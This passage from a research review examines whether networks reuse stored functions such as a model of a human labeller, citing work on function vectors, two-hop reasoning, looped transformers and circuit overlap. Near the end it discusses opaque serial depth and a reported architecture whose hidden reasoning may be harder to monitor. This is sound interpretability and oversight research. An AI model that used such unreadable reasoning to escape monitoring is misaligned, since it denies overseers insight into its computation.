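Which representation the network will share depends on how the tasks are distributed. If they are a uniform sample of all possible functions, every representation that keeps the information in z does equally well on average, because each makes some tasks simpler and others more complex. Zhang, Chen and Chen therefore assume that simple functions of the hidden bits come up more often as tasks. As the number of tasks grows without limit, the best representation then contains each hidden bit separately, up to sign flips and reordering, because scrambling the bits would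 make some of the common, simple tasks more complex. The proof requires that some tasks consist of a single hidden bit. Without such tasks, a network with three hidden bits could do just as well by storing z₁, z₁z₂ and z₁z₃.

The result can fail for some architectures. Degree measures a function's complexity in products of bits, but a network builds functions from its own components, which may make some products hard to compute. Zhang, Chen and Chen prove that for some mismatches between degree and what the network computes easily, the network's simplest solution is a scrambled version of the hidden bits. They also trained small networks on data with ten hidden bits. A linear probe recovered the bits much more accurately from networks trained on 64 tasks than from networks trained on one. But these networks used squaring as their non-linear step, which makes products easy to compute, and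 in preliminary runs the outcome was very sensitive to this choice.

If Ann's choice is one of the hidden variables, a network that reaches the lowest total degree computes it once and reuses it in every task. The argument is stronger for fine-tuning, because pre-training has already produced the representation. Even a single new task then favours reuse if it is simpler in terms of Ann's choice than in terms of the raw data. However, the theorem assumes that training finds the exact minimum, and a usable model of a person is far larger than the one bit that represents Ann's choice.

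### What competence requires

An agent that performs well enough must encode information about its environment, however it was trained. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves this for environments with finitely many states, at least two actions, fixed transition probabilities and a route from every state to every other. The proof assumes that the agent sees the full state, takes a goal as input and chooses its actions without randomness. A goal is a sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between several such sequences. For every goal, the agent's probability of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the highest achievable probability.

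Let P be the probability that a given action leads from one given state to another. The agent's choices then determine an estimate P̂ with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

If P is 0.5 and the agent is perfect (δ = 0), the error is at most 0.1 for n = 51 and at most 0.05 for n = 201. An agent that achieves only half the best possible success rate needs goals about twice as long for the same guarantee.

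The proof extracts P by giving the agent either-or goals and observing its choices, without looking inside it. Suppose Ann accepts a certain offer 30% of the time. The agent must make 100 offers and can meet its goal by getting either at most r acceptances or more than r, but its first action commits it to one of the two. When r is 0, a good agent chooses "more than r". As the experimenter raises r, the agent switches to "at most r" at about 30, which gives an estimate of 30% for Ann's acceptance rate.

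Richens and colleagues point out that their theorem shows that a policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent uses it, for example to plan. A policy could be an enormous table that lists the right first action for every goal. The method would recover the 30% from this table too, although the table doesn't contain that number and the experimenter has to work it out by comparing entries. The table has no function that a second task could reuse, and changing one entry wouldn't change the others. A recoverable model is therefore not necessarily a world model in the sense used here, which requires the network to use it.

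The theorem applies only to agents with goals that take several steps. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent need not encode any transition probabilities if its goals concern only the immediate result of its next action. In a test with 20 states and 5 actions, their method still recovered the probabilities with low average error from agents that failed completely at some goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random or see only part of the environment, and shows that competence on a narrower class of goals is enough.

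Experiments on *model-free* agents, which learn from rewards without a built-in world model, come closer to showing whether a policy uses the information it encodes. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) trained such agents to find food and water and avoid predators on a 96 × 96 grid. The agents could see only a small part of the grid at a time. They first explored in widening loops and later returned directly to places where they had found food. A linear decoder given an agent's internal state could estimate the agent's position 50 to 100 steps into the past or future better than chance.

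Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe this as planning-like behaviour without an explicit world model. That is compatible with the theorem, which allows the model to be implicit. But the agents were also trained to report their current position, through a second output that read from the same internal state as the policy. When they were trained on rewards alone, decoding of the positions fell to chance and the agents did worse in large arenas. The policy may therefore have been reusing a computation that the network learned from the position task. The researchers did not edit the position information to see whether the agent's route changed.

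*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports this kind of intervention on a model-free agent in a puzzle game. The researchers used probes to find how the agent represented its plan, then altered its internal state along the directions the probes identified. They could make the agent form and carry out a worse plan. This is causal evidence that the policy used its internal plan. Extracting a model from behaviour cannot provide such evidence.

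### Small updates in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can make a network reuse an existing function by changing only the weights that select it, supply its inputs and pass on its output. Building the same function again takes many more changes. If a small update is enough to teach a task, the network probably already had most of the computation the task needs.

*Low-rank adaptation*, or LoRA, is a common way to make small updates. It freezes a weight matrix W with d rows and k columns, and adds the product of two thin matrices:

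W′ = W + AB,

where A has d rows and r columns, and B has r rows and k columns. If d and k are both 4,096 and r is 1, training adjusts 8,192 numbers instead of about 16.8 million. With r = 1, the update reads one direction in the layer's input and writes to one direction in its output. That is enough to pass on an existing signal but leaves little room within the layer to compute a new one. As Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, note, LoRA trains less than 1% of a model's parameters.

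Even LoRA can train far more numbers than necessary. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained only a few numbers, which scaled fixed random combinations of the strongest directions in a model's existing weights. They applied this to a language model with 7 billion parameters, using *reinforcement learning* that rewarded correct final answers. Training 13 numbers raised the model's accuracy on school-level maths problems from 76% to 91%. Those numbers take up 208 bits, far too few to describe how to read and solve such problems, so the model must already have had most of the skill. By comparison, Christiano allowed 1,000 bits for locating the labellers' answers in a world model. Some of the improvement may have come from details such as answer format, because the paper also includes a baseline from earlier work in which the same model scored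 88% before training.

Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate worked solutions, reached only 83% with an update of 13 numbers and needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning. Morris and colleagues suggest that imitation makes the model learn irrelevant details of each solution, whereas a right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit per attempt. Developers who want a network to answer as a particular person would usually train it on that person's answers, so the update could be large even if the network was reusing an existing model of the person.

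Vergara-Browne and colleagues directly measure how much information is needed to adapt a model to a task. They define the complexity of a task, given a model, as the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score using the model's weights. No general method can compute this length, so they report the lengths of programs they found, which are upper bounds. Their tasks covered maths, translation and following instructions, and a 151-kilobyte program was enough for strong performance on some of them.

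Models that had only been pre-trained typically needed programs of megabytes to gigabytes to reach their best performance. After post-training, the later stages that turn such a model into a chat assistant, programs several orders of magnitude shorter were enough for the same performance. Morris and colleagues also started from a post-trained model, so training their 13 numbers may have made use of something that earlier fine-tuning had built or made easier to reach.

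A small update limits how much new computation the network can have learned, but it does not show which existing computation the network now uses. The update might select a shortcut, or one of several copies of a function that pre-training had already produced. Ordinary fine-tuning can also change every weight, so it may not find a small update even when one exists.

### Better human models and spare capacity

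As a network gets better at predicting people, calling its human model becomes more useful. If a simple shortcut matches 80% of a labeller's answers, improving the human model from 70% to 95% accuracy makes it the better option. More capable networks also tend to handle more tasks, which favours a shared representation under Zhang, Chen and Chen's theorem. Under Richens and colleagues' bound, agents with longer goals must encode more accurate models of their environment, including any people in it, but they don't have to call those models. A more capable network also knows more facts, though, and could match a well-informed labeller by answering from those instead of calling its human model.

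Greater size could also make reuse less likely. Sharing a function saves weights, but a network with many spare weights can easily store the function twice, and even small networks sometimes learn the same operation twice. Pre-training data includes so much human behaviour that a large network could learn several overlapping models of people. A few thousand fine-tuning examples can select or adjust one of these models, but they contain too little information to build a detailed one from scratch. Spare capacity should therefore lead to copies mainly during pre-training. The fine-tuned behaviour might then use one copy while the network's ordinary predictions use another.

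The nearest measurement across model sizes comes from Morris and colleagues, who found that larger models need smaller updates to reach a given share of their peak performance. On six maths benchmarks, training 16 numbers in a model with 3 billion parameters produced 29% of the average gain from full fine-tuning, while training 13 numbers in a model with 7 billion produced 66%. This fits the idea that larger models have more ready-made functions to call, but those functions could equally be copies or shortcuts.

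No one appears to have published a measurement of how reuse itself varies with model size. Researchers could measure this by fine-tuning models of several sizes from one family to answer as a particular person, then running the same carry-over test on each.

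## How a transformer can call a stored function

A computer program can call any function from any line. It jumps to the function's code, runs it and returns with the result. A transformer cannot jump in this way, because it runs through its layers once, in a fixed order, for each *token* (a word or part of a word) it produces. A function in layer 30 can use the results of layers 1 to 29, but its result cannot reach layer 10 in the same pass.

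Calling a stored function therefore means getting the right information into the residual stream before the layers that compute the function run. A call has four parts:

1. Select the function. The residual stream has to carry a signal that the task needs, say, the model of Ann and not the model of Bob.
2. Supply the arguments. The function's inputs may come from elsewhere in the text. *Attention heads*, the components that move information between tokens, have to bring them to the place where the function runs.
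3. Compute. The function's layers turn the inputs into a result and add it to the residual stream.
4. Read the result. Later layers turn it into an output or pass it to another function.

In the earlier notation r₂(h(s₂(x))), s₂ selects the function and supplies its arguments, h is the computation, and r₂ reads the result. Each part can fail separately. For example, a network could have an accurate model of Ann but fail to select it in the new task.

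### Selecting a function

Early evidence about selection came from Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*. They gave language models prompts containing example pairs, such as words and their opposites, followed by a new word to complete in the same way. They then looked for the attention heads that carried the task:

1. Run the model on many prompts for one task and average each head's output at the last token.
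2. Shuffle the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer demonstrates a task, and run the model again.
3. Replace one head's output in the shuffled run with its average from step 1, and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises.
4. Do this for every head and many tasks, and keep the heads with the largest average effect. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, they kept 10 of 448.
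5. Add together the average outputs of these heads for one task. The sum is that task's *function vector*.

Todd and colleagues then gave the model a single word with no examples and added the function vector to the residual stream about a third of the way through the layers. Across six tasks, accuracy rose from 5.5% to 57.5% in GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. These figures cover only words that the model got right when given ten examples. The antonym vector also worked in ordinary sentences. Even when the prompt ended with "can be understood as a synonym for", GPT-J gave the opposite of the word 53% of the time with the vector and 2% without it.

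The vector seems to trigger a computation rather than just favour certain answers. Adding it in late layers had almost no effect, which suggests that the layers after the insertion point perform the computation. A substitute vector built to favour the same top 100 output words scored only 5% on antonyms, against 48% for the original.

Some vectors can also be combined. Todd and colleagues took the vector for copying the last item in a list, added the one for naming the capital of the first country, and subtracted the one for copying the first item. The resulting vector made GPT-J name the capital of the last country with 60% accuracy, compared with 32% when the model had ten examples of that task. In this case, the model appears to represent the choice of argument separately from the choice of function. The same method failed for translation into French, where accuracy was 6%, compared with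 45% when the model had examples.

Later work has narrowed these findings. In *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) studied *task vectors*, which are closely related to function vectors. They argue that a task vector works like one additional example that combines the examples in the prompt. They predicted that it would therefore fail on *high-rank* mappings, which treat many directions of the input independently and so need more than one example to specify, and they confirmed this in practical language models. On this account, the vector is less like a function's address than like an example from which the model still has to infer the task. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) found that effective vectors tend to form only at certain tokens, such as the colon before an answer. In its experiments, function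 vectors did not work in Google's Gemma 3 models when the prompt contained no examples.

Finding a function vector also does not identify which weights compute the antonym or the capital, so it cannot show whether the model reuses one function or has separate copies of it. The six main tasks were single-word mappings, such as plurals and past tenses, which are far simpler than answering as a particular person would.

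### Two-step questions

Researchers study the other parts of a call with *two-hop* questions, in which the result of one lookup is the argument of the next. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model has to find John Lennon, the *bridge entity*, and then Yoko Ono. The model must answer without writing out any reasoning first.

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) built a set of 82,020 such questions and tested six models with about 7 to 70 billion parameters. For each model, they removed questions it could answer with part of the wording missing, such as "The spouse of Imagine is". To find out when a model had identified the bridge entity (here, Lennon), they copied the activation at "Imagine" into a separate prompt that makes the model describe whatever the activation represents. This method recovered the bridge entity for 46% to 75% of the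 questions the models answered correctly. In a 40-layer model, the bridge entity first appeared at around layer 8 on average, and the final answer appeared at the last token at around layer 17. In 78% to 97% of correctly answered questions, at least one of three methods also detected information passing from "Imagine" to the last token, as the second lookup requires.

Biran and colleagues then examined questions that a model got wrong although it had stored both facts. They took an activation from a later layer, put it back into an earlier layer at the same token, and let the model continue, which gave it a second run through some of its layers. For 32% to 66% of the failures, depending on the model and token, this *back-patching* produced the right answer with at least one pair of layers. The earlier layers evidently had something the later ones lacked, most likely the second fact. These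 rates count a failure as fixed if any pair of layers worked, whereas a practical method would have to choose the layers without knowing the answer. The late appearance of the bridge entity also explains only part of the failures. In four of the six models it appeared later on average when the model failed, but in the other two it appeared slightly earlier.

Models follow the order of the steps less closely when a question has more of them. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, tested two models on questions with up to four steps. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, the final answer to a four-step question was readable at the last token from around layer 4 on average, but the first bridge entity became readable at the subject of the question only between layers 5 and 6. A strict chain of calls could not produce this order. Liu and colleagues suggest that early layers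 recall many related facts at once and later attention layers select among them. Their interventions indicate that this early recall influences the answer, especially in weaker models and on longer questions. They found no such inversion on two-step questions, so their results are compatible with the order Biran and colleagues reported.

Another drawback of real facts is that a model may have seen the subject and the answer together in training. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, reduce this risk by excluding questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, used invented facts instead. They fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o, on separate statements such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was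 born in Showing", then asked where Russ's spouse was born. For 450 of the 693 pairs of facts, the training data also included the two-step question and its answer. On the other 243, every model did no better than chance when it had to answer immediately, even though it recalled the individual facts and did well when it could reason in writing.

The order of the layers cannot be the whole explanation. Balesni and colleagues note that if facts were spread evenly across layers, about half the chains would be in the right order by chance, so accuracy should be around 50%. They also forced the right order in Llama 3 by training only layers 0 to 12 on the first facts and only layers 12 to 24 on the second, but accuracy did not improve. They suspect that the formats don't match. The first fact would teach the model to represent Hay as an output, in whatever form makes "Hay" the next word, while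 the second would teach it to look up Hay as an input. A call could then fail because the first function's result is not in a form the second can use.

The models did better when one of the two facts was real. After Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 on the invented fact that a fictional person's favourite programming language was Scala, it could sometimes name Scala's creator when asked who created that person's favourite language. Accuracy averaged about 20% over 17 sets of invented facts, although the model could recall only about 65% of the real facts it needed. The researchers had no explanation for the difference. The result shows that a lookup learned in pre-training can sometimes accept an argument learned in fine-tuning.

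A newer experiment indicates that practice at combining facts may not teach a general procedure. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. The models reached up to 97% accuracy on single facts but close to 0% on two-step questions, such as when somebody's friend was born. When the researchers added two-step statements about some of the people to the pre-training text, accuracy on two-step questions about those people rose to as much as 76% in the main experiments, but for everybody else it stayed at 1% to 2% in all nine versions of the added text. Karmim and colleagues conclude that the models learned associations tied to particular people rather than reusable logic for combining facts.

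Their largest model had 774 million parameters, and the models in the other experiments date from 2024 or earlier. No one appears to have published an equally controlled test of the leading models of 2026. Balesni and colleagues saw signs that, on real facts, the gap between answering immediately and reasoning in writing first may be shrinking as models grow, but the trend could also arise because larger models have memorised more answers.

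### What would Ann say the capital is?

The same limit applies when one of the steps is a model of a person. Suppose a network with 40 layers is asked, "What would Ann say the capital of Australia is?" Ann names a country's capital if she has heard of it, and otherwise names the largest city. She has never heard of Canberra, so the correct reply is "Sydney". The network's model of Ann takes the true capital as an input, but that model is in layers 10 to 15, and the network doesn't look up capitals until layers 20 to 25.

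| Layers | What they do | First pass | Next pass, if the network first writes "Canberra" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–9 | Recognise names | Ann, Australia | Ann, Australia, Canberra |
| 10–15 | Model Ann | No capital to work with | Canberra becomes Sydney |
| 20–25 | Look up capitals | Australia gives Canberra | Already known |
| 26–40 | Choose the reply | "Canberra" | "Sydney" |

In the first pass, the network retrieves the capital only after the model of Ann has run. It therefore gives the true answer instead of Ann's, so on this question it resembles a direct translator even though it contains a human model. Producing more text does not help unless the text includes the capital, because at every later token, layer 10 can read only what earlier tokens held after layer 9, and none of them held Canberra by then.

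Training could solve the problem within one pass by copying the model of Ann after layer 25. It could also build a second list of capitals before layer 10, which would let the network reuse its model of Ann. A list of capitals probably takes far less space than a model of a person, so a preference for small changes would favour duplicating the list. The network could instead memorise that Ann says "Sydney" for Australia, a shortcut like the associations that Karmim and colleagues found.

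If the model of the labellers runs before the network has worked out the situation they would judge, a human simulator needs either a second copy of part of the network or a way to run the same layers again. Christiano's bit count does not include either requirement.

### Writing the intermediate step

Written reasoning, or *chain of thought*, lets the network run again with what it has written as input. Once it has written "Canberra", that word enters at the first layer, and the model of Ann can use it. The word is also in the network's usual input form, which would remove the mismatch that Balesni and colleagues suspect.

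Each written step allows another call, so the number of layers no longer limits how many functions the network can apply one after another, though each step still has to fit into one pass. Writing out the steps also makes part of the call visible, so an experimenter could change the written "Canberra" to "Paris" and check whether the reply changes to what Ann would say about Paris.

### Running the same layers again

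A *looped* or *recurrent-depth* transformer runs the same layers several times before it produces a token. In the example, the first loop would find Canberra and the second would pass it to the model of Ann, without producing a token in between. Both loops use the same weights, so the transformer needs only one stored model of Ann, which either loop can use.

In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) trained ordinary and looped transformers from scratch to combine facts. The ordinary models struggled with new combinations and with chains of facts longer than those in training. The looped models could handle both, and running more loops at test time let them follow longer chains. But too many loops made their predictions worse, which the researchers call *overthinking*, and this limited the length of the chains they could follow.

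Looping does not guarantee that one step can use another's result. *DiscoLoop* (2026) trained a transformer with two loops on 10,000 single facts and 10,000 two-step questions. The second loop made two-step answers possible, but accuracy on test questions was far from perfect, especially on those unlike the training questions. The paper proposes feeding back word representations along with the hidden activations.

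Other designs feed hidden results back as the model moves through the text. In *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026), a model trained this way answered two-step questions about as accurately as one that reasoned in writing. *Not All Thinking is Created Equal* (2026) gives causal evidence of what such a model does at each hidden step. The researchers made pairs of eight-step problems whose links differed at a chosen depth, then moved the hidden state at one step from one run to the other and checked whether the answer switched. In one of three designs, the results were consistent with a search that moves forward along the chain, using the same weights at each step and covering more than one link at a time. The pattern was weaker or absent in the other two, so training does not always produce a reusable computation, even when the design allows one.

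### How much depth current models have

Theory supports the importance of depth. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) shows that transformers can keep track of a changing state, and decide whether a path connects two points in a graph, if the number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input length. This means adding the same number of layers each time the input length doubles. Under standard assumptions, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve either problem for inputs of every length.

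To compare real models, *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) introduced *opaque serial depth*, roughly the longest chain of computation that does not pass through something people can read. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give a formula for a standard transformer with L layers, activations of d numbers and a text of S tokens:

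depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17),

where the brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up. With 32 layers, 4,096 numbers and 8,192 tokens, the depth is 32 × (48 + 13 + 17) = 2,496 basic operations. Doubling the number of layers doubles this figure, while doubling the width raises it by only about 5%. A much larger model can therefore know far more than its predecessor and still have little more room for calls that depend on one another.

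Sheffield and colleagues found that depth has grown slowly in open-weight models, and that none that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000. Written reasoning does not add depth, because each intermediate result passes through readable words. Ten hidden loops through the same layers, however, give ten times the depth of one.

In September 2026, *The Information* reported that OpenAI had built its Astra model with a new architecture that could make the model's reasoning harder to monitor (Hashim, 2026, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). Some reports suggested that it was a looped transformer. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, responded that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues think this could still be two or three times the depth of OpenAI's previous models. If so, Astra could make more calls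 to stored functions in sequence, including calls to a model of human behaviour, without writing down the results.

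## Whether different tasks share the same components

A network that learns several tasks in one training run may need the same operation for more than one of them. Small networks trained on arithmetic have tended to learn the shared operation separately for each task, while language models often use the same components for different tasks. Part of this difference comes from what researchers count as a component and where they set the cut-off.

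### Learning the same addition twice

In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber looked for the individual weights that a network needs for one operation:

1. Train the network on the whole task, then freeze its weights.
2. Give every weight a switch that either keeps it or sets it to zero. Together, the switches form a *mask*.
3. Train only the switches, on examples of one operation, with a penalty for every weight they keep.
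4. Do the same for the other operation and compare the two masks.

The switches can only be on or off because rescaling the weights might create a new function instead of revealing an existing one.

In the researchers' main test, the network received four numbers and had to output a + b and c + d, keeping only the last two digits of each sum. Each pair had its own input and output units, so the network needed separate weights in its first and last layers. The layers in between could have used the same weights for both sums, but the masks for the two sums had little in common. When the researchers deleted every weight that the mask had kept for a + b, a *feedforward* network, which passes information straight through its layers, still got c + d right 94% of the time. A *recurrent* network, which applies the same weights over several time steps, got it right 100% of the time.

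The network may contain more than two versions of addition. In another test, Csordás and colleagues deleted the weights for a + b only from the middle layers and kept all the input and output weights. Accuracy was then around 90% on both sums, including a + b. They suggest that the network contains several subnetworks that can each do the addition. This makes the low overlap harder to interpret, because a mask keeps just enough weights for the task. Two masks could therefore select different subnetworks even if the network normally uses all of them for both sums.

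The method can detect sharing when it exists. The researchers copied the input and output weights of one sum to the other, so that the middle layers received both pairs in the same form. The masks for those layers then overlapped almost completely. In the unedited network, the two pairs probably reach the middle layers in different forms. To share one adder, the network would have to convert both pairs to a common form and send the two results to different outputs. Csordás and colleagues think this is hard to learn because the same weights must both move and transform the numbers. Balesni and colleagues suspected a similar format mismatch when language models failed at two-step questions.

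The clearest overlap figure comes from an experiment in which a network learned a series of handwritten-digit tasks, each using the same images with the pixels scrambled in a different fixed way. A new first layer could undo each scramble, so the network could have reused all of its later layers. However, it reused less than 20% of the weights until it began to run out of free ones. Sharing in the later layers rose considerably when the researchers set the switches to favour old weights at the start of training. This suggests that the network could reuse the old layers, but ordinary training didn't lead it to do so.

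The researchers also trained networks to add or multiply, using the same input and output units for both operations. These networks shared more weights in the first and last layers than in the middle. Across the experiments, sharing depended more on whether two tasks used the same input and output units than on whether they required the same operation.

Csordás and colleagues trained a transformer to turn commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. They then trained a mask to keep only the weights needed for a subset of commands, which included "jump" alone and combinations of other actions, but no combinations with "jump". The mask would have kept a rule for "twice" that all actions shared, but performance on combinations with "jump" dropped sharply, so the network had been using weights specific to those combinations.

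### Two tasks with most of a circuit in common

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* reports a much more positive result. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick studied GPT-2 Medium, an early language model from OpenAI, on two tasks:

- In *indirect object identification*, the model reads, for example, that Matthew and Robert enjoyed themselves at school, and then has to complete the sentence "Robert gave a ring to". The answer is "Matthew".
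- In *coloured objects*, the model reads that there is a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and has to name the colour of the pencil. The prompt begins with a solved example about other objects.

To find the circuits, they used *path patching*, a form of activation patching that isolates the effect of one component on another. They copied one attention head's output between runs on two nearly identical prompts, such as one in which Robert gives the ring and one in which Matthew does. They held the other heads' outputs fixed so that the change reached only a chosen later component. They started with the heads that affect the answer directly, then worked backwards to the heads that affect those, and so on.

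Both circuits begin with heads that detect a repeated word ("Robert" in one task, "pencil" in the other), and both end with *mover heads*, which copy a word from the prompt into the answer. They differ in how the repetition guides the copying. In the name task, *inhibition heads* steer the mover heads away from the repeated name. In the colour task, *content gatherer heads* direct the mover heads to the right colour by passing on which object the question is about.

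When only the most important 2% of heads at each stage are counted, the circuits for the name and colour tasks contain 32 heads between them and share 25 (78%). Four of the others are used only in the name task and three only in the colour task. Merullo and colleagues also examined two other tasks to see how much overlap to expect between less similar ones. The circuit for choosing a plausible end year for an event had 18 components, four of which were also in the colour circuit (22%). The circuit for naming a country's capital had 16, four of which were in both original circuits (25%). These four heads were all mover heads, which any task that ends by copying a word could use.

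The researchers then tested their account by changing the model's behaviour. GPT-2 Medium always ranked the right name above the wrong one in the first task but chose the right colour only 49.6% of the time, although it always named one of the three colours in the question. Its inhibition heads were active in the colour task, but they attended to right and wrong colours alike. The researchers made three of these heads attend only to the two wrong colours, and did the same with one head that lowers the probability of whatever it attends to. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, and the model made no new mistakes. Changing the three inhibition heads alone raised it to 81.5%.

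The higher accuracy is weak evidence by itself, because the researchers had specified which colours were wrong. The effect on the later mover heads is better evidence. They paid less attention to the wrong colours, and their contribution to the right answer roughly tripled, as expected from the circuit for the name task. The inhibition and mover heads therefore work together in the same way in both tasks, even though the model doesn't normally make good use of the inhibition heads for colours. Merullo and colleagues speculate that information about which object the question concerns arrives too late for the inhibition heads to use. The call to the model of Ann in the capital example fails for the same reason.

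### Arithmetic in digits and in words

Language models can often add numbers written as digits but fail when the same numbers are written as words. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tested whether models that succeed with words do so by using their circuit for digits. They gave 13 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters 2,000 addition and subtraction problems, written in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words.

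For each format they compared pairs of problems such as 44 + 22 and 44 − 22, and estimated how much each internal unit contributed to the difference between the model's answers. The top 1% of units formed the circuit for that format. They measured overlap by dividing the number of units in both circuits by the number in either. If two circuits have n units each and share k of them, the overlap is

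J = k / (2n − k).

| Format | Median accuracy | Average overlap with the digit circuit (J) | Share of units in common (k/n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | – | – |
| English | 36.4% | 0.145 | about 25% |
| Spanish | 17.9% | 0.078 | about 14% |
| Italian | 6.8% | 0.069 | about 13% |

Two randomly chosen sets of this size would share only 1% of their units. Models with more overlap also tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.75 for English and 0.58 for Spanish. The correlation of 0.47 for Italian was not statistically significant. With only 13 models, a common cause could explain these correlations. For example, a model that has seen more Spanish text might have more overlap and also be better at Spanish arithmetic.

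Comparing problems within one model avoids that objection. In English, 12 of the 13 models used the digit circuit significantly more on the problems they solved than on those they got wrong. Accuracy was close to zero when a model hardly used the circuit and higher when it used the circuit heavily, though it still often failed. This pattern fits a model that sometimes fails to call a function, and sometimes calls it with the wrong inputs or misreads its output. Problem difficulty might explain some of the pattern, since a hard problem could both reduce use of the circuit and cause a mistake.

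de Varda and colleagues acknowledge that they measured which units two formats use, but not what the units compute. Circuit use was also not the best predictor of success. In the one model they tested for this, the model's uncertainty about its answer predicted success about equally well in English and better in the other two languages.

### Shared answers instead of shared reasoning

Tasks can also share components simply because they require the same kind of answer. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, by Li, Khargonekar and Shen, shows how difficult this is to rule out. They gave a small language model, Pythia-410M, long strings of Bs and Cs, and found the attention heads through which the balance of letters shifted the model's preference between "yes" and "no". These prompts had no right answer. The researchers then gave the model sixteen reports about, for example,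 whether an item was open or closed, and asked whether more of them supported one state than the other.

The model got 77.2% of these questions right. Ablating eight heads chosen using the letter strings lowered its accuracy by 8.2 percentage points. The drop was 0.8 points for random heads from the same layers and 15.2 points for heads chosen using the reports themselves. The heads from the letter task therefore also contributed to a task that looks very different, either by helping to weigh the evidence or only by helping to produce "yes" or "no".

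Another of their tests suggests that which heads are selected depends heavily on the answer words. They kept the same letter strings but selected heads again for different pairs of answers. Compared with the heads for "various" and "successful", the overlap J was 0.61 for "yes" and "no", 0.39 for "A" and "B", and 0.24 for "cat" and "dog". If the heads only tracked the balance of letters, they should have stayed the same. The interventions also worked only at the last token, where the model prepares its answer. Changing the same heads' outputs at the letters had almost no effect.

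Two tasks may share components because both require the same function, or only because their answers use the same words. A control task that has the same answer words but doesn't require the function would help to separate these explanations. A similar control is needed for the input. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) includes prompts that contain an equation but require no calculation. These can be used to check whether two circuits overlap only because their inputs look alike.

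### Fractured representations

A network can also fail to share a function between parts of a single task. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) proposes that ordinary training tends to produce *fractured entangled representations*. A representation is fractured if separate mechanisms handle the same concept in different contexts, and entangled if mechanisms for unrelated concepts interfere with one another. The paper contrasts this with a *unified factored representation*, in which the network has one mechanism for each concept and can change each independently.

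Their evidence comes from networks that each generate one image. The network takes a pixel's position and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. Running it on every position produces the whole image. Each internal neuron also has a value at every position, so the researchers could display each neuron's values as an image.

Some of these networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images. Visitors chose the ones they liked from a set of 15, and an evolutionary algorithm made varied copies of the networks that drew them. One line of descent led to a symmetrical skull. Kumar and colleagues used gradient descent to train a network with the same structure, starting from random weights, to draw that skull. The two pictures look identical, but the networks produce them differently.

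In the evolved network, symmetry appears in the early layers, and the same weights produce both sides of the face. Changing one weight might widen the mouth or close an eye, but the picture is still a skull. The trained network has no clear symmetry until its final layer, and changing a weight usually distorts the picture and breaks its symmetry. The researchers concluded that this network had learned the two sides separately. They got similar results with two other Picbreeder images and with a more common type of neuron.

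This comparison doesn't show that gradient descent is the cause. The evolved skull descended from images that were already symmetrical, so its network inherited symmetry before it drew a skull. When an earlier study used the same evolutionary algorithm to reproduce Picbreeder images as fixed targets, the networks were larger than the originals, which Kumar and colleagues take as a hint of fracture. Training towards a fixed target may therefore matter more than the algorithm. A network trained to draw only one picture also gains little from learning that skulls in general are symmetrical. Kumar and colleagues suggest training one network on many skulls, and accept that it might then unify the two sides.

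Kumar and colleagues have only indirect evidence about large language models. GPT-3 correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in three out of three attempts, but gave ten as the total for three chickens, two ducks and four geese each time. They consider this clear evidence that the model used different procedures for different objects. It could also have used a single adder but passed it the wrong numbers when the objects were animals. GPT-4 does not make this mistake. Kumar and colleagues note that it may have learned either one general procedure or enough separate ones to cover every case, and its answers alone are not enough to tell which.

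### Why the results differ

The studies that measured overlap counted different things:

| Study | Networks | Components counted | Cut-off | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Csordás and colleagues, scrambled digits | One small feedforward design | Single weights | Weights kept by a trained mask | Under 20%, where 100% was possible |
| Merullo and colleagues, names and colours | GPT-2 Medium | Attention heads | Top 2% at each stage | 78% |
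| Same tasks | GPT-2 Large | Attention heads | Top 10 | 5 of 10 |
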